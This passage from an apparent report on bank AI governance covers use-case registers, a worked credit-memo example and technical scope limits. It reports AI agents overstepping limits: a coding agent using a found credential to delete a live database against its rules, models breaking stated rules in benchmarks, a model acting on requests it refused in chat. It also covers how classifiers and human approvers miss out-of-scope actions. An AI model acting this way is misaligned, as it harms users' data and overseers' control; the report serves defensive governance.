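Fast change is a good argument against requiring a bank to finish validation before it starts using a model. It is a weaker argument for leaving these models out altogether, because both US texts already allow early use under extra controls. It could equally be a reason to check more often.

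Banks did not all want an exclusion. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk even as banks adopted AI, though it wanted the agencies to clarify the guidance. The American Bankers Association welcomed the 2026 text, saying it made room for responsible innovation.

The main objection is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. According to the essay on unanswered questions, applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was indeed slowing careful deployment, but committees and lists of approved tools are probably not enough. One question it raises is whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent it runs.

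The exclusion is also hard to apply neatly. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to its scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. If the language model misreads the payslips in 3% of the 4,000 applications each month, 120 people get a score based on the wrong income. Whoever validates the scorecard has to check the quality of its inputs, which means examining the excluded model.

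Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely, even though the recent guidance set no rules. Harker ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that regulators were raising AI in routine examinations by June 2026. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

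The OCC followed in November with its examiner framework, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. This answers part of the objection, since examiners at national banks now have a written framework to work from. But according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. An examiner can ask how a bank tested its complaint letters but has little to cite if the bank didn't test them.

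In April, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular. In July, the consultancy CRA's paper *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December. Once issued, it will only collect comments, so any new guidance is probably a long way off.

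### Three possible answers

One option is to validate only the uses of the AI model instead of the model itself. The Oxford study strongly supports this, because only a test with real users revealed the problem. But the number of uses makes this difficult. If 2,000 employees each find three tasks for the chat window, the bank has 6,000 uses. Even if 95% of them are trivial or duplicates, testing the other 300 at 40 hours each would take 12,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly seven full-time staff.

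The bank could reduce the number of uses it has to validate by defining them broadly, but a broad definition can hide failures. "Answering customers" might cover both a question about opening hours and a complaint from someone who can't pay. If most customers ask about opening hours and the model answers them well, the average score would look good even if the model handled complaints badly.

A bank could also test the AI model's capabilities and hazards once and reuse the results for every use. This works well for questions that don't depend much on the use, such as whether the model reads Spanish or whether instructions hidden in a document can trick it. If these tests take 30 hours and the bank has 40 uses, sharing the results saves 1,170 hours. The developer may already have run some of the tests, but the bank would need to know which version the developer tested.

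Shared tests are better at ruling out uses than at approving them. The three models in the Oxford study chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, even when given the full scenario. A health service that wanted a chatbot to direct patients could have rejected all three on that result, without recruiting participants. Their 94.9% average on naming conditions would have misled the service by making them look suitable.

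The most cautious approach is to keep general-purpose AI out of any decision that needs a validated model. The scorecard would still decide who gets a card, and the language model would only write the letters. This rule is easy to apply and understand, but it forbids uses that might be valuable, as the physicians' 12-point improvement suggests. It also does nothing about harmful uses that never needed a validated model, such as writing a letter that gives a customer the wrong appeal deadline.

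The rule is also easy to break without noticing. The payslip reader affects the lending decision through the scorecard, and a loan officer who reads an AI summary of an application may base the decision on it. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore doesn't stop the AI model from influencing it.

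The OCC's framework notes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By this reasoning, a bank would do better to restrict AI according to what could go wrong, and to focus its testing where the potential harm is greatest.

Validating uses is the best supported of the three answers, but it isn't practical for a bank without the other two. Shared tests can eliminate unsuitable models with little effort, and a ban can keep models out of high-stakes decisions until someone has tested that use. The invented bank might let its language model draft complaint letters after a trial with its own staff, and read payslips after checking 1,000 readings against the originals. It would not use the model for loan recommendations until it had measured how seeing them changes loan officers' decisions.

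## Approving use cases instead of models

If a bank validates the uses of a language model, it has to approve each use case separately. A use case is one application of an AI system, defined by its task, users, data and allowed actions. Drafting replies to complaints and reading payslips are separate use cases, even if the same model does both. The bank defines each use case, ranks it by how much harm it could do, tests it, enters it in a register and reviews it when something important changes.

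### The OCC's examiner framework

The fullest American account of this procedure is the framework for bank examiners that accompanied the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November. Its 16 components start with the purpose and permitted use of an AI system. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document the following before it starts using a system, and again after any material change:

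- what the system is designed to do, and what it is not designed to do
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it may take
- when a human must review its work or suspend it

The credit card scorecard only returns a number, so its inventory entry didn't need a line on actions. An agent's entry needs one because the same system might be harmless if it can only read an account but dangerous if it can also send money from it. The second item includes "or what" because other software can start an AI system, so a list of approved employees isn't enough.

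The bank then ranks the use case to decide how much testing and supervision it needs. The OCC suggests considering the consequences of a failure, how much authority people have given the system, and how closely they supervise it. The system's technical sophistication matters less. A simple system can do more damage than a far more sophisticated one that makes mistakes more often. Suppose a simple rule-based agent makes 10,000 payments a month and sends 0.1% of them to the wrong account. At $2,000 each, those 10 errors could cost the bank $20,000. Suppose also that a language model makes a mistake in 5% of 1,000 internal drafts. If each of those 50 errors takes 15 minutes to fix at $60 an hour, they cost $750.

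The framework has four illustrative tiers. Nutter (2026), a law firm's monthly report for banks, gives autonomous payment agents and real-time credit decisions as examples of Tier 1, the critical uses. Tier 4 includes internal productivity tools and general questions from employees. These labels can mislead. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework itself, and a person then edited and approved the text. Because the text will guide examinations of national banks, ranking by consequence might put this use above Tier 4, even though it sounds like a productivity tool.

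A human supervising "in the loop" approves each output before anyone uses it, while a human "on the loop" watches the system work and can step in. The OCC warns that approval should be more than a nominal click, and that people review less carefully when they approve many items in bulk, as Nutter notes. This is a weak point in the ranking method, because a bank can put a use in a lower tier on the grounds that a person checks the output, without measuring how well that person checks.

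None of this is required, and Nutter's lawyers say the OCC doesn't even expect banks to assess their own AI risk management against the framework. Banks also don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. But Schroeder (2026) reports for Reuters, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding.

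Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026, before the framework existed, examiners were asking who could step in when a system failed and whether the bank had documented backup plans. A bank with a good register can answer these questions quickly.

A bank with a poor register may not face much pressure to improve it. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A missing register entry is only a documentation problem until it leads to a loss, so examiners will probably find it easier to ask about a bank's register than to make the bank fix it.

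### An assistant that drafts credit memos

A credit memo summarises a loan application for whoever decides on it. Language models are well suited to drafting these memos, and Independent Banker, a trade magazine, describes community banks already using general-purpose tools such as Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT to draft documents. Suppose that in June 2026 the invented bank approves an assistant to draft credit memos. The bank's register entry includes the OCC's items, along with an owner, a tier and the test results.

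| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier and version | UC-031; vendor's assistant, June 2026 version |
| Designed to do | Draft the factual sections of credit memos for small business loans up to $250,000 |
| Not designed to do | Recommend approval or refusal, rate the applicant, or suggest a price |
| Who or what may invoke it | The 20 small business loan officers; no other software |
| Data and systems | Documents in the loan file, read-only; no internet access; no card scores |
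| Actions allowed | Save a draft in the loan file |
| Human review | The loan officer checks the figures and writes the recommendation |
| Suspension | The owner or the model risk group can switch it off; officers then use the old template |
| Tier | 3, on condition that officers reach their own decisions |
| Tests | Drafts from 100 past loan files compared with the originals; 50 requests for a recommendation, none of which produced one |
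| Monitoring | A reviewer checks 20 drafts a month against the loan files |
| Triggers for review | A draft that contains a recommendation or rating; a new version; new users or a new type of loan |
| Owner | Head of small business lending |

The 50 requests for a recommendation test the "not designed to do" line, which a check of ordinary drafts would miss. Even with 50 clean results, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, and the results apply only to the June version.

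In September the vendor updates the model. Some drafts now end by suggesting that the bank refuse the loan, and the loan officers mostly follow the suggestion. Nobody has requested a new use, and the officers may not realise that relying on the model for lending recommendations is one.

Before the update, the officers refused 80 of 400 applications a month, or 20%. Now the assistant suggests refusing 120, and the officers follow 108 of those suggestions. They also refuse 12 other applicants, so refusals rise to 120 a month, or 30%.

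The first draft that contains a suggestion should trigger a review under the entry. But someone has to notice the suggestion, and most of the bank's controls won't help them do that.

| Control | Would it reveal the problem? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly check of 20 drafts | No | The reviewer compares figures with the loan file, and the figures are right |
| Access log | No | Approved officers are using an approved tool |
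| Loan officer's sign-off | No | The officers agree with the suggestions |
| Back-test of defaults | No | An applicant who never got a loan can't default on it |
| Monthly refusal rate | Perhaps | The rise is too large to be chance, but managers may blame the economy |
| Notice of a new version | Yes, if the bank retests | Repeating the June tests would probably produce some recommendations |
| Automatic search of drafts for words such as "refuse" | Yes | It should find an example within days |

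The failure of the sign-off matters most because the bank relied on it when it chose Tier 3. Each officer handles only 20 memos a month, so overwork probably doesn't explain the failure. The bank could have tested the officers' independence in advance by giving them old loan files, 20 of which contained a wrong suggestion. If they accepted 15 of the 20 suggestions, their review would be a poor safeguard, and the use would belong in a higher tier.

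Nutter points out that the OCC treats activity outside the approved purpose as a potential control failure even when the output looks reasonable. That would apply here even if the suggestions are good, as the head of small business lending might argue. The bank also has no evidence of whether they are good, because it didn't lend to the 40 extra applicants refused each month and can't see how many would have defaulted. Suppose each loan is for $100,000, with the 3% margin and 60% loss on default used for the small business card. If 2% of those applicants would have defaulted, refusing them loses the bank about $72,000 in profit a month. If 10% would have defaulted, refusing them saves it $120,000.

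The bank should first stop the suggestions, perhaps by returning to the June version or having software remove them. Someone then has to reread the files for all 324 refusals that followed a suggestion over the three months. The bank refused about 120 more applicants than usual in that time, but the totals don't show which ones. US law can also entitle a refused applicant to the main reasons for the decision. If an officer simply followed the assistant, the reasons in the bank's letter may not be the real ones.

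If the lending department wants to keep the suggestions, it can request a new use case with its own tier and tests. To measure how much the suggestions influence officers, the bank could hide them for a random half of the applications and compare refusal rates. With 200 applications in each group, it could probably detect a ten-point difference within a month. To learn whether the suggestions improve decisions, the bank would have to make some of the loans that the assistant suggests refusing and wait at least a year for the results.

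### State examiners, Singapore and federal agencies

Like the OCC's framework, the September 2026 state playbook is a guide for bank examiners and has risk tiers. It also lists documents that examiners may request, according to Pape. This list shows a small bank which records to start keeping. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the playbook covers generative AI, so it applies to systems that the 2026 guidance leaves out. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has also set up an AI advisory group with members from universities, the industry and nonprofit organisations.

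Singapore goes further, because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) addresses its guidelines to the institutions themselves. In its November 2025 draft, MAS proposed that each institution identify where it uses AI, keep an accurate and current inventory, and rank uses by their impact, their complexity and how much the institution relies on the AI. The OCC prefers not to rank by technical sophistication, so a complex model that only drafts internal notes might rank higher in Singapore than in the United States. It is reasonable to count complexity if it makes a system harder to test, but a bank that gives it too much weight will focus on sophisticated systems and neglect simpler ones that could do more harm.

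If the final guidelines, like the draft, treat the inventory as part of risk management systems, institutions will need one by October 2027, a year before the controls over an AI system's life cycle are due. That order makes sense because an institution has to find its uses of AI before it can control them.

US federal agencies have the longest experience with registers of this kind. A December 2020 executive order required them to list their AI use cases and publish the lists, with exceptions for sensitive ones. The 2024 edition of the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* records each use's intended purpose, outputs and stage of development, whether it affects people's rights or safety, and whether to withhold the entry from the public. The part that identifies each use has no field for what the AI must not do, so a reader can learn what an agency meant to use AI for but would struggle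 to recognise a use that had gone beyond that purpose.

Auditors have found many errors in these inventories. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and that 15 of those 20 had gaps or mistakes in their entries. In a 2024 audit of the Department of Homeland Security, the GAO looked at the two cybersecurity uses in the department's inventory and found that one wasn't AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them, but didn't check whether they described AI.

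These audits are a few years old, and agencies have had new instructions since. They are still a useful warning for banks because the agencies were legally required to keep the lists and knew that outsiders would read them, whereas a bank's register is private and no US rule requires one. The GAO also found it easier to check what agencies had listed than to find what they had left out, and the same is true for banks.

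### When a new purpose changes who is responsible

Under the European Union's AI Act, changing what an AI system is for can change a company's legal duties. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. In bank model governance, by contrast, the bank that uses a model decides what to approve it for.

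The Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

Suppose a European bank buys the memo assistant from a vendor that sells it for summarising documents. If the bank then uses it to recommend whether to lend to a sole trader, who is an individual, the bank probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the applicant is a company, this high-risk category doesn't apply, even though the assistant does the same task. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, which might cover factual drafting. But systems that profile people can't use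 that exemption, and summarising someone's finances may count as profiling.

The change would add a lot of compliance work. A deployer of a high-risk system mainly has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A provider also has to run a risk management process, write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. The original vendor normally has to help by providing information. But if the vendor clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, it doesn't have to hand over its documentation. A bank that ignores a restriction such as "not for credit decisions" could therefore take on a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

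Article 25 works best when a company decides to change a system's purpose. It is less clear how the article applies to loan officers who gradually start following suggestions nobody asked for. A bank with a precise register entry could at least show what it had approved and when it discovered the change. Article 25 matters less to a bank that builds its own assistant on a purchased AI model, because that bank is probably the provider already.

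Only some of the Act's duties clearly apply today. The bans on certain practices and the duty to promote staff knowledge of AI took effect in February 2025, and the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems, including credit scoring, were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A bank should check the current timetable before it treats those duties as binding.

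### Uses that never reach the register

Employees can start using AI without telling anyone. Pape (2026) reports in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that a bank employee uploaded customer data to an AI app the bank hadn't authorised. The bank says it contacted the vendor in time to keep the data out of any model's training. A register couldn't have prevented this, since the employee never asked for approval.

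A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, suggests that such behaviour is common. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% said they hid their use of it. The survey covered all industries, and banks probably have stricter rules and more closely controlled computers than most employers. It is also nearly two years old, and many more people use AI now. People may under-report breaking the rules, even in an anonymous survey.

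If 60% of the invented bank's 2,000 employees use AI and a quarter of those break its policy, 300 people are breaking it. Blocking AI websites on office computers would stop some of them, but others would use their phones, where the bank can't see what they type. The bank may do better to offer an approved tool that is nearly as good and let staff register low-risk uses in a few minutes. It could also ask everyone to list the AI tools they used last month and promise not to punish honest answers. This promise would weaken deterrence somewhat, but finding out about these uses is more important than disciplining people for them.

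Unregistered use can also begin when a vendor adds AI features to a product the bank already uses. Nutter advises banks to consider requiring notice of such changes in their contracts. Without that notice, a bank's loan software could start summarising applications before the bank had tested the new use case or assigned it an owner and a tier.

### Entries that are too broad or too many

Staff can stretch a vague register entry as easily as a vague restriction on the scorecard. If UC-031 had said "help loan officers with credit memos", suggesting refusals would have counted as help, and no trigger would have applied. Departments may prefer such wording because it saves them from filing another request. Before approving an entry, a reviewer can ask what staff are likely to try next and check that the entry rules out at least the riskiest of those uses.

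Narrow register entries create more work. In July 2025 the GAO reported that AI uses at 11 federal agencies had grown from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282. A bank whose register grew that fast could easily end up approving renewals without reading them.

Ranking use cases makes the workload manageable. Suppose the hypothetical bank has 300 use cases and its vendors update their models four times a year. Spending 40 hours on each use case after every update would take 48,000 hours a year. The bank could instead vary the time by tier.

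| Tier | Use cases | Hours per update | Total hours per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 4 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | | 1,000 |

The work would take 4,000 hours a year, or just over two full-time staff. The memo assistant would get only two hours of review after the September update, but that could be enough. If 30% of drafts contain a suggestion to refuse, a reviewer who reads ten has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would need to check the drafts against the "not designed to do" line instead of checking the figures again.

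The bank would not retest the 150 uses in Tier 4, which is reasonable only while they stay harmless. A general question-and-answer tool belongs there until a loan officer pastes in an application and asks whether to approve it. The bank can check a small random sample of Tier 4 prompts for requests like this. If 1% of prompts ask for a lending decision, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such request. Reading 300 short prompts takes a few hours.

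## Technical limits on a deployed model

The register entry for the credit memo assistant forbids recommendations but can't stop the model from writing them, so a bank can also build some limits into the software. The bank can give the model written instructions, train it to decline other tasks, screen users' requests, and restrict the data and tools the model can reach. It can also sort the logs by purpose afterwards to find misuse that the other limits missed.

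### Written instructions

The easiest limit to set is a system prompt, which is text that the bank writes and the software places ahead of every request. The bank might use it to instruct the model to answer questions about card accounts and refuse everything else. The bank can change the prompt in minutes, but the model may not follow it.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested system prompts on 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't answer, with examples. In English, the researchers sent each assistant 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also sent the exam questions disguised to look on topic. The table shows average results for six of the 26 models.

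| Model | Legitimate questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

The best models of 2025 did well on undisguised questions, but the others varied widely. If a bank switched to a cheaper model, the same prompt could therefore fail to limit the new model.

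Adding a reminder of the instructions after each request helped some models. With it, Llama 3.3 refused 98% of undisguised off-topic questions and still answered 98% of legitimate ones. But the same reminder cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 97% to 57%. A bank that tested only refusals would have missed this drop and considered the reminder a success.

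These models are now old, and an exam question is easy to recognise as off-topic. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) gave eight newer models a harder test, with 30 security-testing tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a stated rule. In one task, an agent had to look for a code in a restricted help-desk ticket without changing who owned the ticket. It could read the code only by making itself the owner, so the right response was to stop.

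The models kept to the rules in 34% to 87% of runs. The model that scored 87% could complete only 12% of the tasks even without rules, so it may often have failed before it could break one. Among the more capable models, Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the rules in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 34%. Writing the rules in formal language made no consistent difference. These figures are close to a worst case, because most real jobs can be finished without breaking the rules.

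A model can also follow its instructions less closely over a long session. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people testing computer security with language models, describes a case in which a model's suggestions included testing a network outside the agreed scope. The tester picked that option, and the model treated the choice as permission.

A bank also cannot assume that an agent will refuse to take an action just because it refuses to discuss it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models' replies in chat with their actions when they had tools. In the worst case, a model went ahead with 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

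### Training the model to decline

A bank with enough access to a model can train it further to refuse anything outside its job. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways to do this on small models of the time. In one experiment, they wanted a model to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and judging whether a review was positive. They trained it to refuse maths and programming, then tested it on maths, programming and unfamiliar kinds of request, such as recipes.

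| Method | How it works | Legitimate requests refused | Maths and programming refused | Unfamiliar requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt alone | Instruction before each request | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | Training on correct answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | Training that disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests | 10% | 100% | 79% |
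| Probe | Separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at refusing unfamiliar requests than it was with the system prompt alone, because it had learned to refuse only maths and programming rather than everything outside its job. In other experiments, fine-tuning did much better when the examples of unwanted requests were more varied, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it when a developer can collect such examples. Most methods worked with as few as 128 training examples, so the variety of examples seems to matter more than the number.

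These results come from models far weaker than today's, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing methods. Circuit breakers were hard to tune, and both they and probes still require access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. A bank that trains its own version has to repeat the work and the tests when it moves to a new model.

### Screening requests

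A screen is a separate classifier that reads each request before the main model does. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, uses one in the assistant that helps scientists submit their work. According to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), a short call to a language model labels each message as on-topic or off-topic. The assistant then helps with questions about submissions and declines sales pitches and job applications. The extra call adds some cost and delay to every message.

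False alarms are usually the larger problem. Suppose a bank's assistants receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 2% are out of scope. A screen that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would miss 1,000 out-of-scope requests and flag 29,400 in-scope ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out of scope | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Legitimate | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
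| Total | 48,400 | 951,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only 19,000 of the 48,400 alarms, or about 39%, are correct. Legitimate requests are 49 times as common as out-of-scope ones, so the screen's small error rate on legitimate requests produces more false alarms than correct ones. If only 0.2% of requests were out of scope, about 6% of alarms would be correct.

A second, slower check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a design for a coding agent, though its classifier judges the agent's actions instead of users' requests. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. After the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases.

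If the bank's screen had those final error rates, it would stop 16,600 out-of-scope requests, miss 3,400 and block 3,920 legitimate ones. About 81% of the requests it blocked would be out of scope. It would miss 2,400 more out-of-scope requests than the first screen and block 25,480 fewer legitimate ones. The first screen is better only if a miss does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. That might be true for a tool that gives debt advice, but probably not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

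The average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which builds a screen using only examples of permitted requests, warns that wrong refusals may fall unevenly across groups of users or topics. For example, a tenth of the bank's legitimate requests might come from customers writing in their second language. If the screen blocks 12% of those requests and 2% of the other legitimate ones, the overall false-alarm rate is still 3%.

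### Limiting what an agent can do

Instructions, training and screens all make an out-of-scope action less likely. Permissions can make it impossible, as an incident in April 2026 showed.

On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, while trying to fix something unrelated. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a token, a stored credential that works like a password, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The whole process took about nine seconds.

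The agent was working under written rules against this sort of action. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* quotes one from the agent's own statement about the deletion: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, but the agent deleted the database through Railway's own interface, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did. The statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event in reply to a question.

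The token was a bigger problem than the wording. PocketOS's founder said the company had created it just to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete data. It gave access to everything in the account. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or one environment within it, such as a test copy. If the agent had found only a token for the test copy, Railway's servers would have rejected the command to delete the live database, whatever the agent had concluded.

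Railway's dashboard also let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same delay to those commands and recovered the data. This kind of limit helps even when someone has set the permissions badly.

For the essay *9 seconds*, the former financial regulator mhsu2112 used AI models to write a trial accident report from public sources, so its findings are provisional. The report found that a person with the same token could have done the same damage as the AI agent at PocketOS, but the agent did it much faster. A separate memo, also written with AI help, adds that PocketOS thought of the agent as a development assistant kept away from live systems, when it had access to a credential that reached them. The essay recommends that banks rank agents by what they can actually do. A bank could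 check this by listing every credential an agent can find, including those that staff have left in files, and what each one allows.

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that when an agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, someone has to configure each new capability. Users get impatient and widen the limits themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command.

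### Who approves each action

An agent can ask a person for approval before each risky step, but people get used to saying yes. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced the command in one approval request per session with an obviously dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

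Outside researchers got much worse results from similar classifiers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on routine jobs such as deleting old files. The classifiers approved between 54% and 93% of the agents' out-of-scope actions, and using more capable models as classifiers didn't reliably improve the results.

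The two results are compatible because the second test examined a different kind of mistake. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone, but deleting a colleague's old files looks just like deleting your own unless you know that the job covers only yours. In the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

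The researchers then added one sentence to each request that said whose files, which system and which project the job covered. The table shows the classifiers' decisions on the same actions before and after this addition.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
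| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Unlike a stricter screen, the extra sentence reduced both kinds of error. When the agents repeated the jobs with the scope written down, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Agents often broke written rules in ScopeBench, probably because its tasks, unlike these jobs, couldn't be finished within the rules. A bank can therefore give its agents an acceptable way to stop and report that a job is impossible.

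The researchers' rules were complete because they took their sentences from the answer key, whereas a bank's own rules will have gaps. In some of the remaining errors, Codex's classifier approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it predicted that the damage would be small or reversible. A bank that wants firm scope limits has to tell the classifier that low risk doesn't count as permission.

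### Sorting logs by purpose

A bank can also have a language model read the logs afterwards, label the purpose of each request or agent session, and compare that purpose with the register. This doesn't block anyone, so false alarms only take up reviewers' time.

In ScopeBench, a judge model read complete records of what agents had done and found 331 rule-breaking runs that a check of the final result had missed, out of 558 in total. In many of these runs, the agent had still failed at the task. An expert who reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts found that it had missed no violations, but it was right in only 36 of the 50 cases where it reported one. The expert standard is itself uncertain, because all five reviewers agreed on only 68 of another 100 records.

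In Caldwell and colleagues' tests, the judge cost an average of $0.23 per record. At that price, checking the memo assistant's 400 monthly drafts would cost $92 a month, and checking a million requests would cost $230,000. Short requests should cost less to check than long agent sessions, and the bank could check only a sample. The judge also had a detailed list of what was forbidden in each task. The bank would need to write such a list for every use case, and a vague register entry wouldn't be much help.

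A classifier that raises too many false alarms to block requests can still measure how much misuse there is. The calculation, which ScopeBench also uses, is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

In the earlier example, the screen flagged 4.84% of requests, so the true share of out-of-scope requests is (4.84% − 3%) ÷ (95% − 3%) = 2%. If the flagged share rose to 6.68%, the true share would have doubled to 4%, though the bank couldn't be sure whether any single request was out of scope. The bank first has to measure the screen's two error rates by checking a sample of requests by hand, and it has to measure them again when users' habits change.

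Log review comes too late to prevent an action like the PocketOS deletion. It is better suited to misuse that builds up over weeks, if the logs contain signs of it.

### The same request for a different decision

Some scope creep can't be detected from the request. For example, a loan officer might ask the memo assistant to summarise an applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and paste the summary into a credit memo, as the bank intended. A few months later, the officer might send the same request but refuse anyone whose summary mentions a missed payment, without reading the rest of the file. The assistant hasn't recommended anything, and the topic, user, data and wording are the same as before.

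A topic screen can't separate the two uses when the requests have similar text. If 20,000 of the million requests fed unapproved decisions but looked like all the others, the screen would flag 3% of both groups. It would catch 600 of the 20,000 and wrongly flag 29,400 legitimate requests. Only 2% of its alarms would be correct, the same as picking requests at random. A more accurate screen would do no better, because the text doesn't show how the output will be used.

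The other limits can't detect a change in use either. Training can't teach a model to refuse a request that is usually legitimate, and permissions let the officer open the file for both the old use and the new one. The bank could make users choose a purpose from a list before they get an answer, but an officer who doesn't realise that the use has changed will choose the old one.

The bank is more likely to notice a change in how officers use the summaries if it looks at their decisions. Suppose 100 of the 400 monthly applicants have a missed payment, and officers used to refuse 30 of them but now refuse 60. If the refusal rate for everyone else stays the same, the overall rate rises from 20% to 27.5%, while the rate for applicants with a missed payment doubles. That should be enough reason to ask the officers how they are using the summaries.

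## What AI developers restrict and disclose

A bank that rents a language model depends on its developer, which decides which uses to forbid and knows things about the model that the bank can't find out for itself. The guidance in OCC (2011) called for the vendor of any model to give the bank test results and evidence of how it designed the product and what the product is for. The vendor should also state the model's limitations and where using it could cause problems. After the sale, it should keep monitoring the model and share the results with its clients.

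The Federal Reserve's 2026 text has a shorter section on vendors than the 2011 guidance, and it allows for vendors keeping their code, data and methods private. Because the text also leaves out generative AI, no US model risk guidance now covers what a bank should ask an AI developer for, though the questions in the 2011 guidance are still worth asking.

### What developers publish

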